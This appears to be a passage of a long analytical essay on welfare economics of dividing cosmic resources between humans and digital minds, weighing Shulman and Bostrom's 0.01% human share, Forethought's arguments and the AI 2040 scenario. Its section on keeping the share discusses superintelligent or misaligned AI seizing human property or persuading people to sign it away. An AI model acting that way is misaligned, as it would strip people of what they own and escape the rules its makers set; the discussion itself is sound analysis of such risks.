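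The result treats the value of a life as the number of years multiplied by the welfare of each year. Hall and Jones make the same assumption in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health. A third car adds little to a rich person's welfare, but another year lets them enjoy everything they already have. That share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and the model projects more than 30% by the middle of this century. Over the same fifty years, life expectancy rose 13%, from 68.2 to 76.9 years. The spending pattern fits the claim that extra years lose value more slowly than extra goods do, but people still cannot come close to buying years in proportion to their resources.

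On the total view, it may not matter whether resources go to new people or longer lives. *The Spaceship Problem Re-Examined* (Jouvet, Pestieau and Ponthière, 2008) compares populations that live the same total number of years on a planet of fixed size. If crowding has no effect on welfare, many short lives are as good as a few long ones on the total view, while the smallest population with the longest lives is best on the average view. If crowding affects welfare, either can be better on the total view, because deaths leave more space for the survivors.

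Copying a person works like adding people. If doubling a mind's speed doubles its energy use, and what matters is how much time the person experiences, then running a mind faster works like lengthening a life. Either way, humans who could live as software would have welfare proportional to their resources, even if nobody had another child.

Some people deny that an exact duplicate of a person adds any value. They compare running the same simulation on two computers to doubling the thickness of one computer's wires, which changes the hardware without adding an experience. Others reply that each copy enjoys its life no less because the other exists. Even if duplicates add nothing, the limit on how many distinct people could add value is very high. A hundred independent yes-or-no differences between people allow 2^100, or about 10^30, distinct combinations, far more than the number of people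 the Sun could support. The limit matters in practice only if people who are merely similar also add much less than people who are very different.

Additional years could likewise lose value as a life becomes repetitive. Hall and Jones mention a variant in which lifetime welfare grows as a power of lifespan. With a power of one half, 10,000 times the energy produces 100 times the welfare, so a 0.01% share of the endowment provides 1% of the welfare that the whole would. If lifetime welfare instead rises with the logarithm of lifespan, the same share again provides a large fraction of that welfare.

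### The lifespan argument against AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The July 2026 post on permanent inequality objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which some people own far more galaxies than others.

According to the post, an owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. This claim depends on negentropy, the capacity to do useful work, which every living or thinking thing uses up. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much negentropy as one, and people could turn it into proportionally more years of experience.

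The claim about the galaxies' contents is sound if the galaxies are similar in size. The claim that lives would lengthen in proportion is more doubtful, because it assumes that a life ends only when its energy runs out. One year of the Milky Way's starlight, if stored, would supply one person at today's average rate of energy use for more than 10^34 years. Even if that person thought and used energy a million times faster, the supply would last 10^28 years, about a billion billion times the present age of the universe. An accident, the decay of the hardware or the decay of matter might well end the person's life first, and another 999 galaxies would then not lengthen it.

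The owner could use the energy sooner by running even faster, but the speed of light limits how fast a single mind can run. Signals in human nerves travel at up to about 100 metres per second, and light is only three million times faster. A computer smaller than a brain could raise this limit somewhat. To use a galaxy's energy faster than that, the owner would need a larger mind or copies. The value to the owner would then depend on how welfare grows with mental capacity, or on whether the copies' years count as the owner's own.

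If lifespan does rise in proportion to galaxies, how much the poorer person loses still depends on what the later years are worth. If every year is worth the same, they get a thousandth of the richer person's lifetime welfare. If each doubling of lifespan adds the same welfare, going from 80 years to 10^34 takes about 107 doublings, and the richer person's other 999 galaxies add only about ten more. The poorer person then gets about 91% of the richer person's gain over a present-day life. Hall and Jones assume that every year is worth the same, but only for ordinary lifespans.

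If every year is worth the same, the argument also gives less support to equality than it seems to. Moving a galaxy from a rich owner to a poor one would take as many good years from the first as it gave to the second, so total welfare would stay the same. The case against the epilogue would then have to rest on fairness or on giving priority to people with shorter lives, because the usual point that resources do more good for the poor would no longer hold.

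### How quickly people could multiply

Biological reproduction is slow compared with the growth in resources considered here. Mexico's population tripled in 59 years, doubling every 37 years. If all of humanity grew at that rate, it would take about 1,400 years to reach the best population for 0.01% of the Sun and 1,900 years to reach the best population for the whole Sun. The size of the share would therefore hardly limit the population for the first thousand years or more.

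The Sun should keep shining for about five billion more years, so 1,900 years is very short by comparison. Filling galaxies would take longer because settlers have to reach them. At the Mexican rate, people could fill 10^22 Sun-like stars in under 5,000 years if the stars were all nearby, but ships that left today could travel at most 5,000 light years in that time. After that, population could grow no faster than the volume of space that ships had reached.

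Slow reproduction matters much more to anyone who discounts the welfare of future people. With no discounting, almost all the value comes after the population has stopped growing, and 0.01% of the Sun provides 0.01% of the possible total. If welfare counts for 1% less each year, that share rises to about 1.4%. At 3% a year it is 74%, nearly the same as for a fixed population, because the discount rate exceeds the rate of population growth and most of the value comes in the first few centuries. But at 3%, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for only a twentieth as much as it would today, which is hard to defend if the only difference is the date.

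Discounting has a similar effect on a single long life. Koopmans shows that it makes the best plan use more of the resource early and run out sooner. Applied to the logarithm, his formula gives a lifespan of

*T* = ln(1 + *ρY*)/*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the discount rate and *Y* is how many years the stock would last at the best undiscounted rate. The discounted welfare of the whole life is also proportional to *T*, so it rises only with the logarithm of resources.

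Suppose that a 0.01% share could last someone a billion years and the whole could last ten trillion. At a discount rate of 1%, they would spread the share over about 1,600 years and the whole over about 2,500, so the share would be worth 64% as much as the whole. The same formula applies to someone who doesn't discount but has a 1% chance each year of dying in an accident that resources can't prevent. If that annual risk were one in a trillion, the share would be worth only 0.04% as much as the whole. The share's relative value therefore depends on how far resources can reduce the risk of fatal accidents, as well as how long they can sustain a life.

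People might also choose not to multiply. Economists expect the world's population to be shrinking in the twenty-second century, so assuming a constant population doesn't obviously underestimate growth. But a small group that kept growing could eventually outnumber everyone else. A thousand people whose descendants doubled every 37 years would reach the best population for 0.01% of the Sun in about 2,300 years, only 900 years later than if all of humanity had grown at that rate. Without discounting, the 75% figure would hold over the long run only if everyone, including groups that wanted to expand, kept their numbers and lifespans roughly fixed.

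## Counting moral aims, rank and power

A person who has every comfort and as long a life as they want may still have uses for a galaxy. They might want to do good with it, to own more than somebody else, or to be strong enough that nobody can take what they have. These aims can change the value of a 0.01% share as much as the choice of welfare curve does.

### The abundance argument

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether great wealth would make people altruistic. Most people want things for themselves but also want, at least a little, to do good. The value they get from spending more on themselves usually falls quickly, while the value they get from spending more on moral aims falls slowly or not at all. Someone who becomes a million or a billion times richer should therefore reach a point where they value the next unit of resources more for their moral aims than for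 their own comfort. Beyond that point, they would spend nearly everything on their moral aims, even if they cared about them only slightly.

A moral aim of this kind affects the running example in the same way as the earlier weak linear good. If spending an average person's present resources on the aim is always worth a hundred-millionth of a doubling, people spend nothing on it until they have 144 million times today's average. If they divide 0.01% of the Sun equally, they each spend 93% of their portion on the aim, and if they divide the whole Sun equally, they each spend more than 99.999%. With this aim included, the 0.01% share delivers about 0.02% of the possible gain instead of 70%.

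Forethought accepts most of this reasoning but not the optimistic conclusion. The argument implies that spending will move to whichever aims have the slowest diminishing returns, and these need not be altruistic. Some people might collect galaxies for their own sake, build ever more shrines to themselves, or follow an ideology that can absorb any amount of resources. Whether the aim is admirable makes no difference to the value of a tiny share. A person who values shrines in proportion to their number loses as much from getting only 0.01% of the resources as a person who values happy people in the same way.

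There are theoretical reasons to expect some moral aims to be linear. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought points out that, among theories of population ethics that meet some standard conditions, only those linear in population size let people judge the good they can do here without knowing how much good exists in distant galaxies. Even if moral value has diminishing returns, they may depend on the total amount of good in the universe. If that total is far larger than anything humans can add, each human contribution is worth almost as much as the last.

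Other moral aims require limited resources. Ending extreme poverty or curing malaria would take far less than 0.01% of the Sun, so people with only such aims would lose little by giving up the rest.

### What billionaires' giving shows

Billionaires' current giving suggests that wealth does not make people altruistic. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. It also reports that the fraction people give has very little correlation with wealth, and that the correlation may even be negative within rich countries.

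The Swiss bank UBS (2026) puts billionaires' wealth at $19.7 trillion, which lowers the share of income they give away to about 5% if the amount they give hasn't changed. Financial News' *UBS counts 3,302 billionaires with record combined wealth of almost $20trn* (2026) gives their number, so the average billionaire would earn about $300 million a year and give away about $15 million.

Forethought says only that this "weakly suggests" that much greater wealth won't raise the fraction people give. Even that may be a little strong, because billionaires don't consume most of the other 94%. They leave much of it invested, and some intend to give it away later or when they die, which a single year's figures would miss. Many also hold shares for the control they give over a company, so keeping the money can be a way of keeping power.

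The figures also come from people who are far poorer than those the argument concerns. A billionaire who spends $40 million a year is spending about 4,000 times a world average income of $10,000. The person in the example above would give nothing at that level and 93% at two billion times the average. Present giving therefore can't rule out a weak linear preference that would dominate once people were far richer.

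The evidence could also mean that people set aside a fixed fraction of their resources for moral aims. Someone would do this if the value of both their own consumption and their moral spending were logarithmic, with a weight of 94% on consumption and 6% on moral spending. Doubling their resources would then double both kinds of spending and always add the same amount of value, so 0.01% of the Sun would again give them 70% of the possible gain. So the evidence against the abundance argument, if anything, mildly supports logarithmic utility.

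### Goods that many people value for moral reasons

People's moral spending may also depend on whether others join in. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to factory farming. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid. Everyone may therefore prefer that all contribute, even though nobody contributes alone.

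Forethought's February 2026 model builds on the earlier example of a person with $10,000. That person spends $400 on basics, whose value is the square root of the amount spent, and $9,600 on simulations of themselves, which are worth 0.025 per dollar. The full model has 10 billion such people, who share $100 trillion equally, and adds a third good that they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each dollar anyone spends on this shared good is worth 5 × 10^−12 to each person. A person acting alone gets five billion times as much value from a dollar spent on simulations, so they spend nothing on the shared good.

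Now suppose that all 10 billion people agree to match one another's spending on the shared good. Each dollar one person commits then raises total spending by $10 billion, which is worth 10^10 × 5 × 10^−12 = 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar of simulations, so nobody buys simulations any more. People also stop buying basics sooner, at $100, because the value of another dollar of basics has fallen to 0.05 by then. They spend the remaining $9,900 on the shared good.

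| Situation | Basics | Simulations | Shared good | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody coordinates | $400 | $9,600 | $0 | 20 + 240 = 260 |
| Everybody coordinates | $100 | $0 | $9,900 | 10 + 495 = 505 |
| One person breaks the agreement | $400 | $9,600 | $0 | 20 + 240 + 495 = 755 |

The agreement nearly doubles the value each person gets, although nobody has become less selfish. But a person who breaks it gets even more, because the others keep contributing to the shared good.

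Forethought thinks that governments can solve this problem with taxes. It has less hope for social norms, which work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, and it found voluntary contracts surprisingly hard to design. With advanced technology, people might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid paying for it. With fewer than five billion people, a dollar contributed under an agreement would be worth less than a dollar spent on simulations, and a dictator who owned all $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on simulations. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, under a government that can still collect taxes.

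A more speculative solution needs no government. The universe may contain huge numbers of distant agents who make decisions in similar ways. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence about those agents' choices would expect that if they give a dollar to the shared good, many of the others do too. Even a dictator would then have a reason to pay for it. This solution depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the distant agents' choices correlate with one's own.

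#### Preferences that break the result

Coordination doesn't change how people divide their resources if they spend a fixed fraction on each aim. The agreement works by making each unit contributed yield 10 billion times as much of the shared good, but these people would contribute the same fraction regardless. Forethought notes that this fits present behaviour, since donors who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar very rarely shift money from their own consumption to charity.

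Spreading power widely can reduce spending on a shared good if private wants have a ceiling. Suppose everyone wants $10,000 of private goods and prefers them to the shared good even after an agreement. Ten billion people with $10,000 each will spend nothing on the shared good. A dictator with the same wants who held all $100 trillion would spend $10,000 privately and have the rest left for the shared good.

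People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a dollar of benefit to their nation a hundred times as much as a dollar of benefit to everyone. If a tenth of the world's people belong to the same nation and feel the same way, an agreement among them is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as an agreement among all 10 billion people. If people's values have nothing in common, there is no shared good to pay for. If they share a wish to punish wrongdoers excessively, coordination could make the world worse.

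#### Moral aims and the other 99.99%

For people with the preferences in the model, once each person has $100, the value of any further resources is proportional to their amount. A 0.01% share of a vast endowment would therefore let humans make only 0.01% as much of the shared good as the whole endowment would. But they would value the good just as much if someone else made it, so the value of the outcome to them also depends on what digital minds do with the rest.

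Let *q* be the ratio of the good digital minds do with a unit of resources to the good humans would do with it, judged by human standards. The split is then worth *f* + (1 − *f*)*q* of what humans could achieve with everything. If *q* is 0.9, the split is worth 90%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's estimate without assuming anything about how human welfare flattens out as resources grow. If digital minds do nothing that humans care about, the value is 0.01%, and if they do things humans consider terrible, it is negative.

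A high *q* requires close agreement about values, and Forethought doubts that even humans would agree that closely. Two people who both want to maximise happiness could disagree about which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. They would mostly make the same improvements with ordinary resources, but if they had whole galaxies to use, each might think the other was wasting nearly everything.

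### Rank

Some goods are positional, meaning their value depends on what other people have. One of Forethought's examples is wanting more galactic-scale art installations than a rival. Even a vast endowment can't raise everyone's rank at once, so the part of welfare that depends on rank can't improve for everyone.

In the running example, suppose welfare is log2(*x*) + *w* log2(*x*/*z*), where *x* is a person's resources, *z* is the average resources of the people or groups they compare themselves with, and *w* is how much they care about rank. If humans divide their share equally and compare themselves only with one another, *x* equals *z* and the second term is zero, so the share still provides 70% of the possible gain.

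If humans instead compare themselves as a group with the owners of the other 99.99%, they are 13.3 doublings behind. If *w* is 1, the gain from 0.01% of the Sun falls from 31 doublings to about 18, or 40% of what humans would gain by owning everything with no rival. If *w* is above 2.3, they would feel worse off than they do today.

That comparison treats all digital minds as one rival. Humans might instead compare themselves with individual minds, which could reverse the result. If more than 82 trillion digital minds divided the other 99.99% equally, each of them would have less than each human.

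Scott Alexander doubts that rank would trouble people as much as they fear. His early 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, answers an essay which predicts that AI would freeze today's inequality, because nobody could rise by working and all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Alexander notes that the galaxy has 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires. Rich people might settle on their own planets, and most people would then never meet anyone richer than themselves. Others could live in virtual worlds where they were the richest person around.

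He also expects that an equal division would soon give way to new inequalities. If early investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, nine doublings more than a friend who had spent everything and was living on the next $50,000. People alive today could also have a thousand years of savings by the time later generations began to save.

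*You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* suggests competing for something other than wealth. If humanity fills millions of galaxies, future historians will vastly outnumber the people alive today and could study almost every one of us. Alexander thinks it would be a waste to spend these years trying to own a moon 20% bigger than everyone else's instead of trying to be remembered for helping. Fame is positional too, but an audience that large could give even minor figures more attention than any celebrity gets today.

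Things that nobody can make more of are harder to replace. Alexander expects land on Earth and genuine old artefacts to rise enormously in value. If every bidder becomes a billion times richer, the number of beaches stays the same, so the best ones go to whoever has the largest share of total wealth. Humans with 0.01% of the endowment could lose such things to any digital minds that wanted and could buy them.

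### Dividing the stars by present wealth

*If the stars were given out today* divides the 2 × 10^21 stars in the affectable universe by wealth. It uses wealth shares from a 2024 UBS report and a total wealth of $450 trillion, so each dollar corresponds to about 4.4 million stars. The table repeats the calculation for 8.2 billion people and adds the case where humans as a whole receive 0.01%.

| Wealth today | People | Share of wealth | Stars each from the whole | Stars each from 0.01% | Doublings compared with an equal portion |
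|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 3.1 × 10^9 | 310,000 | −6.3 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 7.2 × 10^10 | 7.2 million | −1.8 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 5.9 × 10^11 | 59 million | +1.3 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 7.7 × 10^12 | 770 million | +5.0 |
| $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 2.5% | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1.9 trillion | +16.2 |
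| Over $50 billion | 26 people | 0.6% | about 5 × 10^17 | about 50 trillion | +21 |

The last two rows are part of the group above them. More recent figures are similar. According to EconoTimes' *UBS Report Estimates 58 Million Adults Hold 48.4% of Global Wealth* (2026), millionaires are still 1.5% of adults, and 42.1% of adults have less than $10,000. Statement's *UBS Bank Declares* (2026) gives the poorer group's share of wealth as 0.6%, so they would get a seventieth of an equal portion instead of an eightieth.

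Even people in the poorest group would each receive hundreds of thousands of stars, because the endowment is so large. If it were only the Milky Way, with 100 billion stars, 0.01% would be 10 million stars, or one for every 820 people. A whole star would then cost $45 million of present-day wealth.

With logarithmic utility, dividing the human share according to wealth leaves the average person about three doublings worse off than dividing it equally, even if everyone within each of the first four groups gets the same amount. That is as bad as losing seven-eighths of the human share and dividing the rest equally. For the Sun, dividing by wealth lowers the average gain from 70% of the possible total to 63%. The real loss would be larger, because some people own nothing or are in debt and would get no stars.

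### Whether humans could keep their share

All these figures depend on people keeping what they receive. Lermen's *On owning galaxies* argues that they probably wouldn't, because property depends on power. Property rights are entries in government databases, and somebody has to be able to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) could likewise take what humans own, or legally persuade them to sign it away. Several such AIs might respect one another's property, but Lermen sees no reason for them to respect human property too. He adds that an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

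In a reply to Lermen, Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But he thinks AIs might instead keep following the published rules their companies write for them, which require them to serve users and obey national law. Governments and businesses would then survive the transition mostly intact, and money could keep its value. Lermen objects that companies wrote those rules for chatbots, and that training an AI to follow them in ordinary conversations doesn't give it the goal of following them when it could seize power.

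Other writers are similarly divided. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd to assume that people will respect private ownership of galaxies indefinitely while calling for heavy wealth taxes, which are themselves a way of not respecting it. By contrast, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses Assadi's argument that property rights are a stable way for parties to coordinate. If that is right, AIs that relied on property rights among themselves would have some reason not to weaken them by robbing humans. The argument is most convincing if humans and AIs hold property under the same rules, since separate rules would let AIs rob humans without endangering their own property.

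Shulman and Bostrom's split would leave humans with 0.01% of resources. If military strength is proportional to resources, the owners of the other 99.99% would be about 10,000 times as strong as humans. Even with a 10% share, humans would be outmatched nine to one. Their safety would have to come from law, the values of the digital minds, or some technical safeguard.

Insecurity lowers the value of the share under every welfare curve. If the zero point is 8.7 doublings below life today, a secure 0.01% of the Sun is worth 75% as much as the whole. A one-in-five chance that the other owners take the share and leave humans to die lowers that to 60%, assuming that humans who owned everything would be safe. Even if welfare saturates so quickly that a secure share is worth almost 100%, any such risk above 10% brings the share's value below 90%.

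Humans might also never receive a share. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system and turn the lead into permanent superiority.

Ownership is harder to enforce between galaxies than on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbours might not learn for millions of years that an aggressor had conquered a galaxy, so threatening punishment would do little to deter the attack. The space supplement to *AI 2040*, which Forethought quotes, would put a superintelligent guardian on every probe that leaves the solar system. The name "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its citizens. If the guardians worked, a tiny share would be as safe as a large one, and whatever inequality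 existed when the probes left would also be protected.

### Claims that people can sell

The *AI 2040* scenario puts its plans for space in an epilogue and in the supplement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team took this material out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people broadly receive claims on space and can trade them for assets on Earth. Wealthy people buy many of the claims, so the ownership of galaxies partly reflects the distribution of wealth before advanced AI.

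One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, doubts that this would happen, because there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. The arithmetic supports this doubt, at least for present fortunes. If billionaires spent all $19.7 trillion they have on the claims of 8.2 billion people, each person would get about $2,400. For someone who lives on $10,000 a year, that is less than a third of a doubling for one year. An equal portion of the affectable universe is worth about 111 doublings. Under the logarithm, they should sell at that price only if they think their chance of ever benefiting from the claim is below about 0.3%.

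Many people might think that about a galaxy they will never visit. Others could sell because they have already satisfied their wants. Forethought expects people who value additional resources less and less to trade most of their resources in distant space to people with linear preferences, who care more about the extra galaxies. If the sellers understand what they are giving up, both sides gain, although the buyers end up with most of the universe.

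*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* expects worse bargains. It compares the epilogue to Russia after the fall of the Soviet Union, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people had gained control. The space supplement suggests a waiting period before people can sell. The post goes further and proposes making claims inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, lease them for a thousand years or borrow against them. It cites as precedents bans on selling organs and rules against transferring pension rights.

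Whether a ban on selling would help depends on why people want to sell. It would protect someone who underestimated the claim or needed cash urgently, but harm someone who had no use for a galaxy and would rather have a better life on Earth. A waiting period helps the person in a hurry and does less harm to the person who has thought it through. It does nothing for someone who doubts that the claim will ever be honoured, because waiting doesn't make the claim more secure.

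The post also proposes leaving most of space unallocated at first. People would receive everything within 1,000 light years now, and a later competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. In a similar idea from the supplement, people receive 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. Delay would let later generations correct mistakes and would make a fortune held when advanced AI arrives less decisive. It might also reduce the incentive to grab wealth or resist safety measures before then.

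However, every later round gives groups a reason to multiply. A commenter on the post notes that people could clone themselves to claim more, and its author answers that the rules could count all of a person's clones as one claimant. That would keep people from gaining through exact copies, but a group could still gain by raising many children to share its aims. The author says that forcing beliefs on children would violate their rights, but ordinary upbringing could have much the same effect.

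## Working out what the human share costs digital minds

Any resources that go to humans are unavailable to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the split is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Their estimate assumes that digital welfare rises in proportion to resources, and whether it does depends on how digital minds would become super-beneficiaries.

Most of the nine paths that Shulman and Bostrom list raise the welfare curve without changing its shape. One is to build minds without an imbalance that evolution may have created between pain and pleasure. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. If removing this imbalance multiplied the welfare from every unit of resources by a thousand,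 digital minds would lose a thousand times as much welfare by giving up the human share, but the same percentage of their total. The Arb Research commentator doubts some of these paths in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, noting, for example, that a mind that never tires of a pleasure might repeat it forever and miss the balance of goods that some theories require of a good life. These objections don't change the percentage either.

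Four of the paths do affect the shape:

- Copying gives a straight line. If another 20 watts always runs another mind with an equally good life, twice the resources produce twice the welfare.
- Speed gives nearly a straight line at first. Computer chips already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and doubling a mind's speed takes about twice the hardware, so it also doubles the years the mind experiences per calendar year. Close to the limits of the technology, each further gain in speed costs more.
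- Cheap preferences saturate. A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button once. After that, more resources do nothing for it.
- Larger minds could bend the curve either way, because nobody knows whether a mind's capacity for welfare grows more slowly or more quickly than the cost of building it.

The commentator is right that copying shows only that digital minds will be numerous, not that they get more welfare from each unit of resources. But for their total welfare to rise in proportion to resources, it requires only that each copy uses the same amount of resources as the last and has the same welfare.

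Copying also makes most of the other curves close to linear. When a mind has reached its top efficient speed, or has had its button pressed, the remaining resources can run another mind like it. If a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, the best policy on the total view is to build the smallest minds that have any welfare worth counting, and doubling the resources then doubles their number. Putting everything into a few giant minds is better only if welfare grows faster than resource use. Even giant minds must have a largest workable size, if only because signals would take years to cross a mind that spanned several stars. Once they reach that size, extra resources go into more giants, and total welfare is again linear in resources. Digital welfare should therefore be close to linear unless something limits the number of minds, such as a law that rations reproduction.

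### The cost under each curve

Suppose that a fixed number of digital minds divide the Sun's output equally, and that each one's welfare is logarithmic in its resources. Giving humans 0.01% of the output leaves each digital mind with 0.9999 times as much, a loss of log2(1/0.9999), or 0.00014 doublings. The same transfer gives each human 31 doublings. If a doubling counts equally for humans and digital minds, the total human gain exceeds the total digital loss as long as there are fewer than about 2 × 10^15 digital minds.

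The table gives the loss as a percentage of the welfare digital minds could get from the whole Sun. The saturating row assumes that 1% of the Sun would satisfy all their wants, and that their welfare rises in a straight line up to that point. The logarithmic row assumes that the whole Sun would give each of them 44 doublings of resources, as it would give humans.

| Digital welfare | Cost of giving humans 0.01% | Cost of 1% | Cost of 10% | Human share that costs 1% |
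|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Logarithmic, fixed number of minds | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Square root of resources | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Linear | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Square of resources | 0.02% | 2% | 19% | 0.5% |

Giving humans a 0.01% share reduces digital minds' welfare very little in every row. If welfare grows as a power *p* of resources, giving up a small share *f* reduces it by a fraction of about *p* × *f*, so welfare would have to grow as the hundredth power of resources for a 0.01% share to reduce it by even 1%. The only real exception is a threshold. If digital minds wanted a single project that needed more than 99.99% of the Sun, the human share would prevent it.

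The shape of digital minds' welfare curve matters much more for larger human shares. Giving humans 10% of the Sun instead of 0.01% would raise them from 70% to about 92% of their possible gain under logarithmic utility. Digital minds would lose very little welfare if their own utility were logarithmic and their number fixed, but they would lose a tenth of their possible welfare if it were linear. A total utilitarian could not avoid a large loss by capping the digital population, because the cap would itself prevent nearly all the welfare that the resources could have produced.

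### The cost in minds

A human brain uses roughly 20 watts. If a digital mind needs the same amount, 0.01% of the Sun's output would power about 2 × 10^21 minds, or about 230 billion for every human alive. The same share of the output of 10^22 Sun-like stars would power about 2 × 10^43 minds.

In an illustration by Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human life for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. The average person uses 2,300 watts today, so that ratio gives 19 watts per mind, close to the figure of 20 watts. The commentator points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will need less energy than humans. But even if each mind needed the full 2,300 watts, the human share of the Sun could support 1.7 × 10^19 of them.

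These numbers are the basis of the total utilitarian objection to the split. Someone who thinks each additional good life makes the world better has no reason to ignore the loss of 2 × 10^21 of them, even if that is only 0.01% of the total. Cutting the human share from 0.01% of the Sun to a millionth would still leave each person with 20 million times today's energy. Each person would lose 6.6 doublings, and the freed energy could support about 35 billion minds per doubling lost. Even if a digital life were worth only a billionth as much as a human doubling, the cut would raise total welfare. Much the same argument applies to the remaining millionth.

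#### Replies to the objection

One reply is that we have no duty to create new minds, however happy they would be. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". They object that this principle, taken strictly, would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The commentator answers that one can deny that creating happy people is good without believing that an act is good only if it benefits some particular person, so the climate example does not refute this weaker claim.

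Either way, the reply fails once digital minds exist. A company might routinely delete an old mind and use the hardware for a new edition, much as companies now replace software. Minds that could live for ages would then die young, and the energy in the human share could keep them alive. Existing minds could also use that energy to run faster and experience more years.

Another reply appeals to rights. Many moral theories don't require people to give up their property to whoever would benefit most, and forbid taking other people's. Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary political principles would tend to shrink the human share anyway. An equal basic income for humans and rapidly multiplying digital minds would fall below what a human needs to survive. The commentator thinks this conclusion is hasty, because welfare states already pay more to disabled people, whose needs are greater, and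 few people call that discrimination. At most, this comparison justifies paying humans enough to live on, which takes far less than 4.7 trillion watts each.

People might also be entitled to favour their own kind, as states are more generous to their citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to excuse the oppression of other groups. Favouring one's own kind also might not exclude digital minds, since an AI that works as someone's assistant or adviser may be closer to them than a stranger on another continent. Shulman and Bostrom prefer to defend the human share as a practical compromise, whether or not it is ideal. They compare it to societies' support for minorities that are expensive to look after, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

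A total utilitarian has reason to accept the compromise because it may improve the odds that digital minds get nearly everything. Suppose they have an even chance of getting everything without a deal. Conceding 0.01% is worthwhile if it raises their chance of getting the rest from 50% to just over 50.005%. Once the outcome is settled, however, taking the human share would increase total welfare, so the arrangement would have to rest on something besides utilitarian calculation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, though they ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to secure their consent.

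How digital minds use their 99.99% should also matter far more to a total utilitarian than the human share does. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the best uses of resources probably produce much more value per unit than almost all others, just as a few experiences are far better than the rest. If digital minds got only half the possible value from their part of the Sun, the loss would be about 5,000 times the loss from the human share.

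### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

The objection assumes that an extra happy life adds as much value when 10^25 others exist as when none do. Someone could instead hold that total value is bounded, meaning that it can't exceed some finite limit in any possible universe. The first trillions of happy minds would then add a great deal of value but the last trillions very little, so giving humans a large share would barely reduce total value.

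One reason for such a view is that valuing resources linearly seems fanatical. Forethought gives the example of a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people live in our solar system. If value is linear in resources, a guarantee of this utopia is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future among the galaxies and extinction otherwise. If value grows faster than resources, even a high risk of extinction could be worth taking to settle space slightly sooner.

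Forethought replies that the ceiling makes little practical difference if far more good exists elsewhere than we could ever add. In that case, value rises almost in proportion to what we add, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Forethought makes the same argument about moral aims with diminishing returns.

Suppose the value of the universe is *W*/(*W* + 0.01), where *W* is the total amount of good in it, measured so that *W* = 1 is the most that digital minds could produce with everything reachable from Earth. This value approaches a ceiling of 1 and is halfway there when *W* is 0.01. If nothing good exists elsewhere, giving humans half of the endowment reduces the value that digital minds could add by only 1%, and giving them 0.01% reduces it by 0.0001%. Now suppose that the universe is 154 times as large as the part we can reach and that the rest is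 equally full of good, so that *W* is 153 before we do anything. The reductions are then 49.8% and 0.0099%, almost exactly what they would be if value were linear in *W*.

The argument also requires our part to be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. Being small compared with the universe is not enough. Suppose that every additional 0.01 of good closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The slope then halves with each additional 0.01 wherever one starts, so the good that exists elsewhere makes no difference to the percentages. Half of the endowment would always provide nearly all of the value that the whole could add. But anything we do would be worth almost nothing in a full universe compared with an empty one, so anyone unsure which universe they live in would have to choose almost entirely as if it were empty.

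### Testing the argument with other populations

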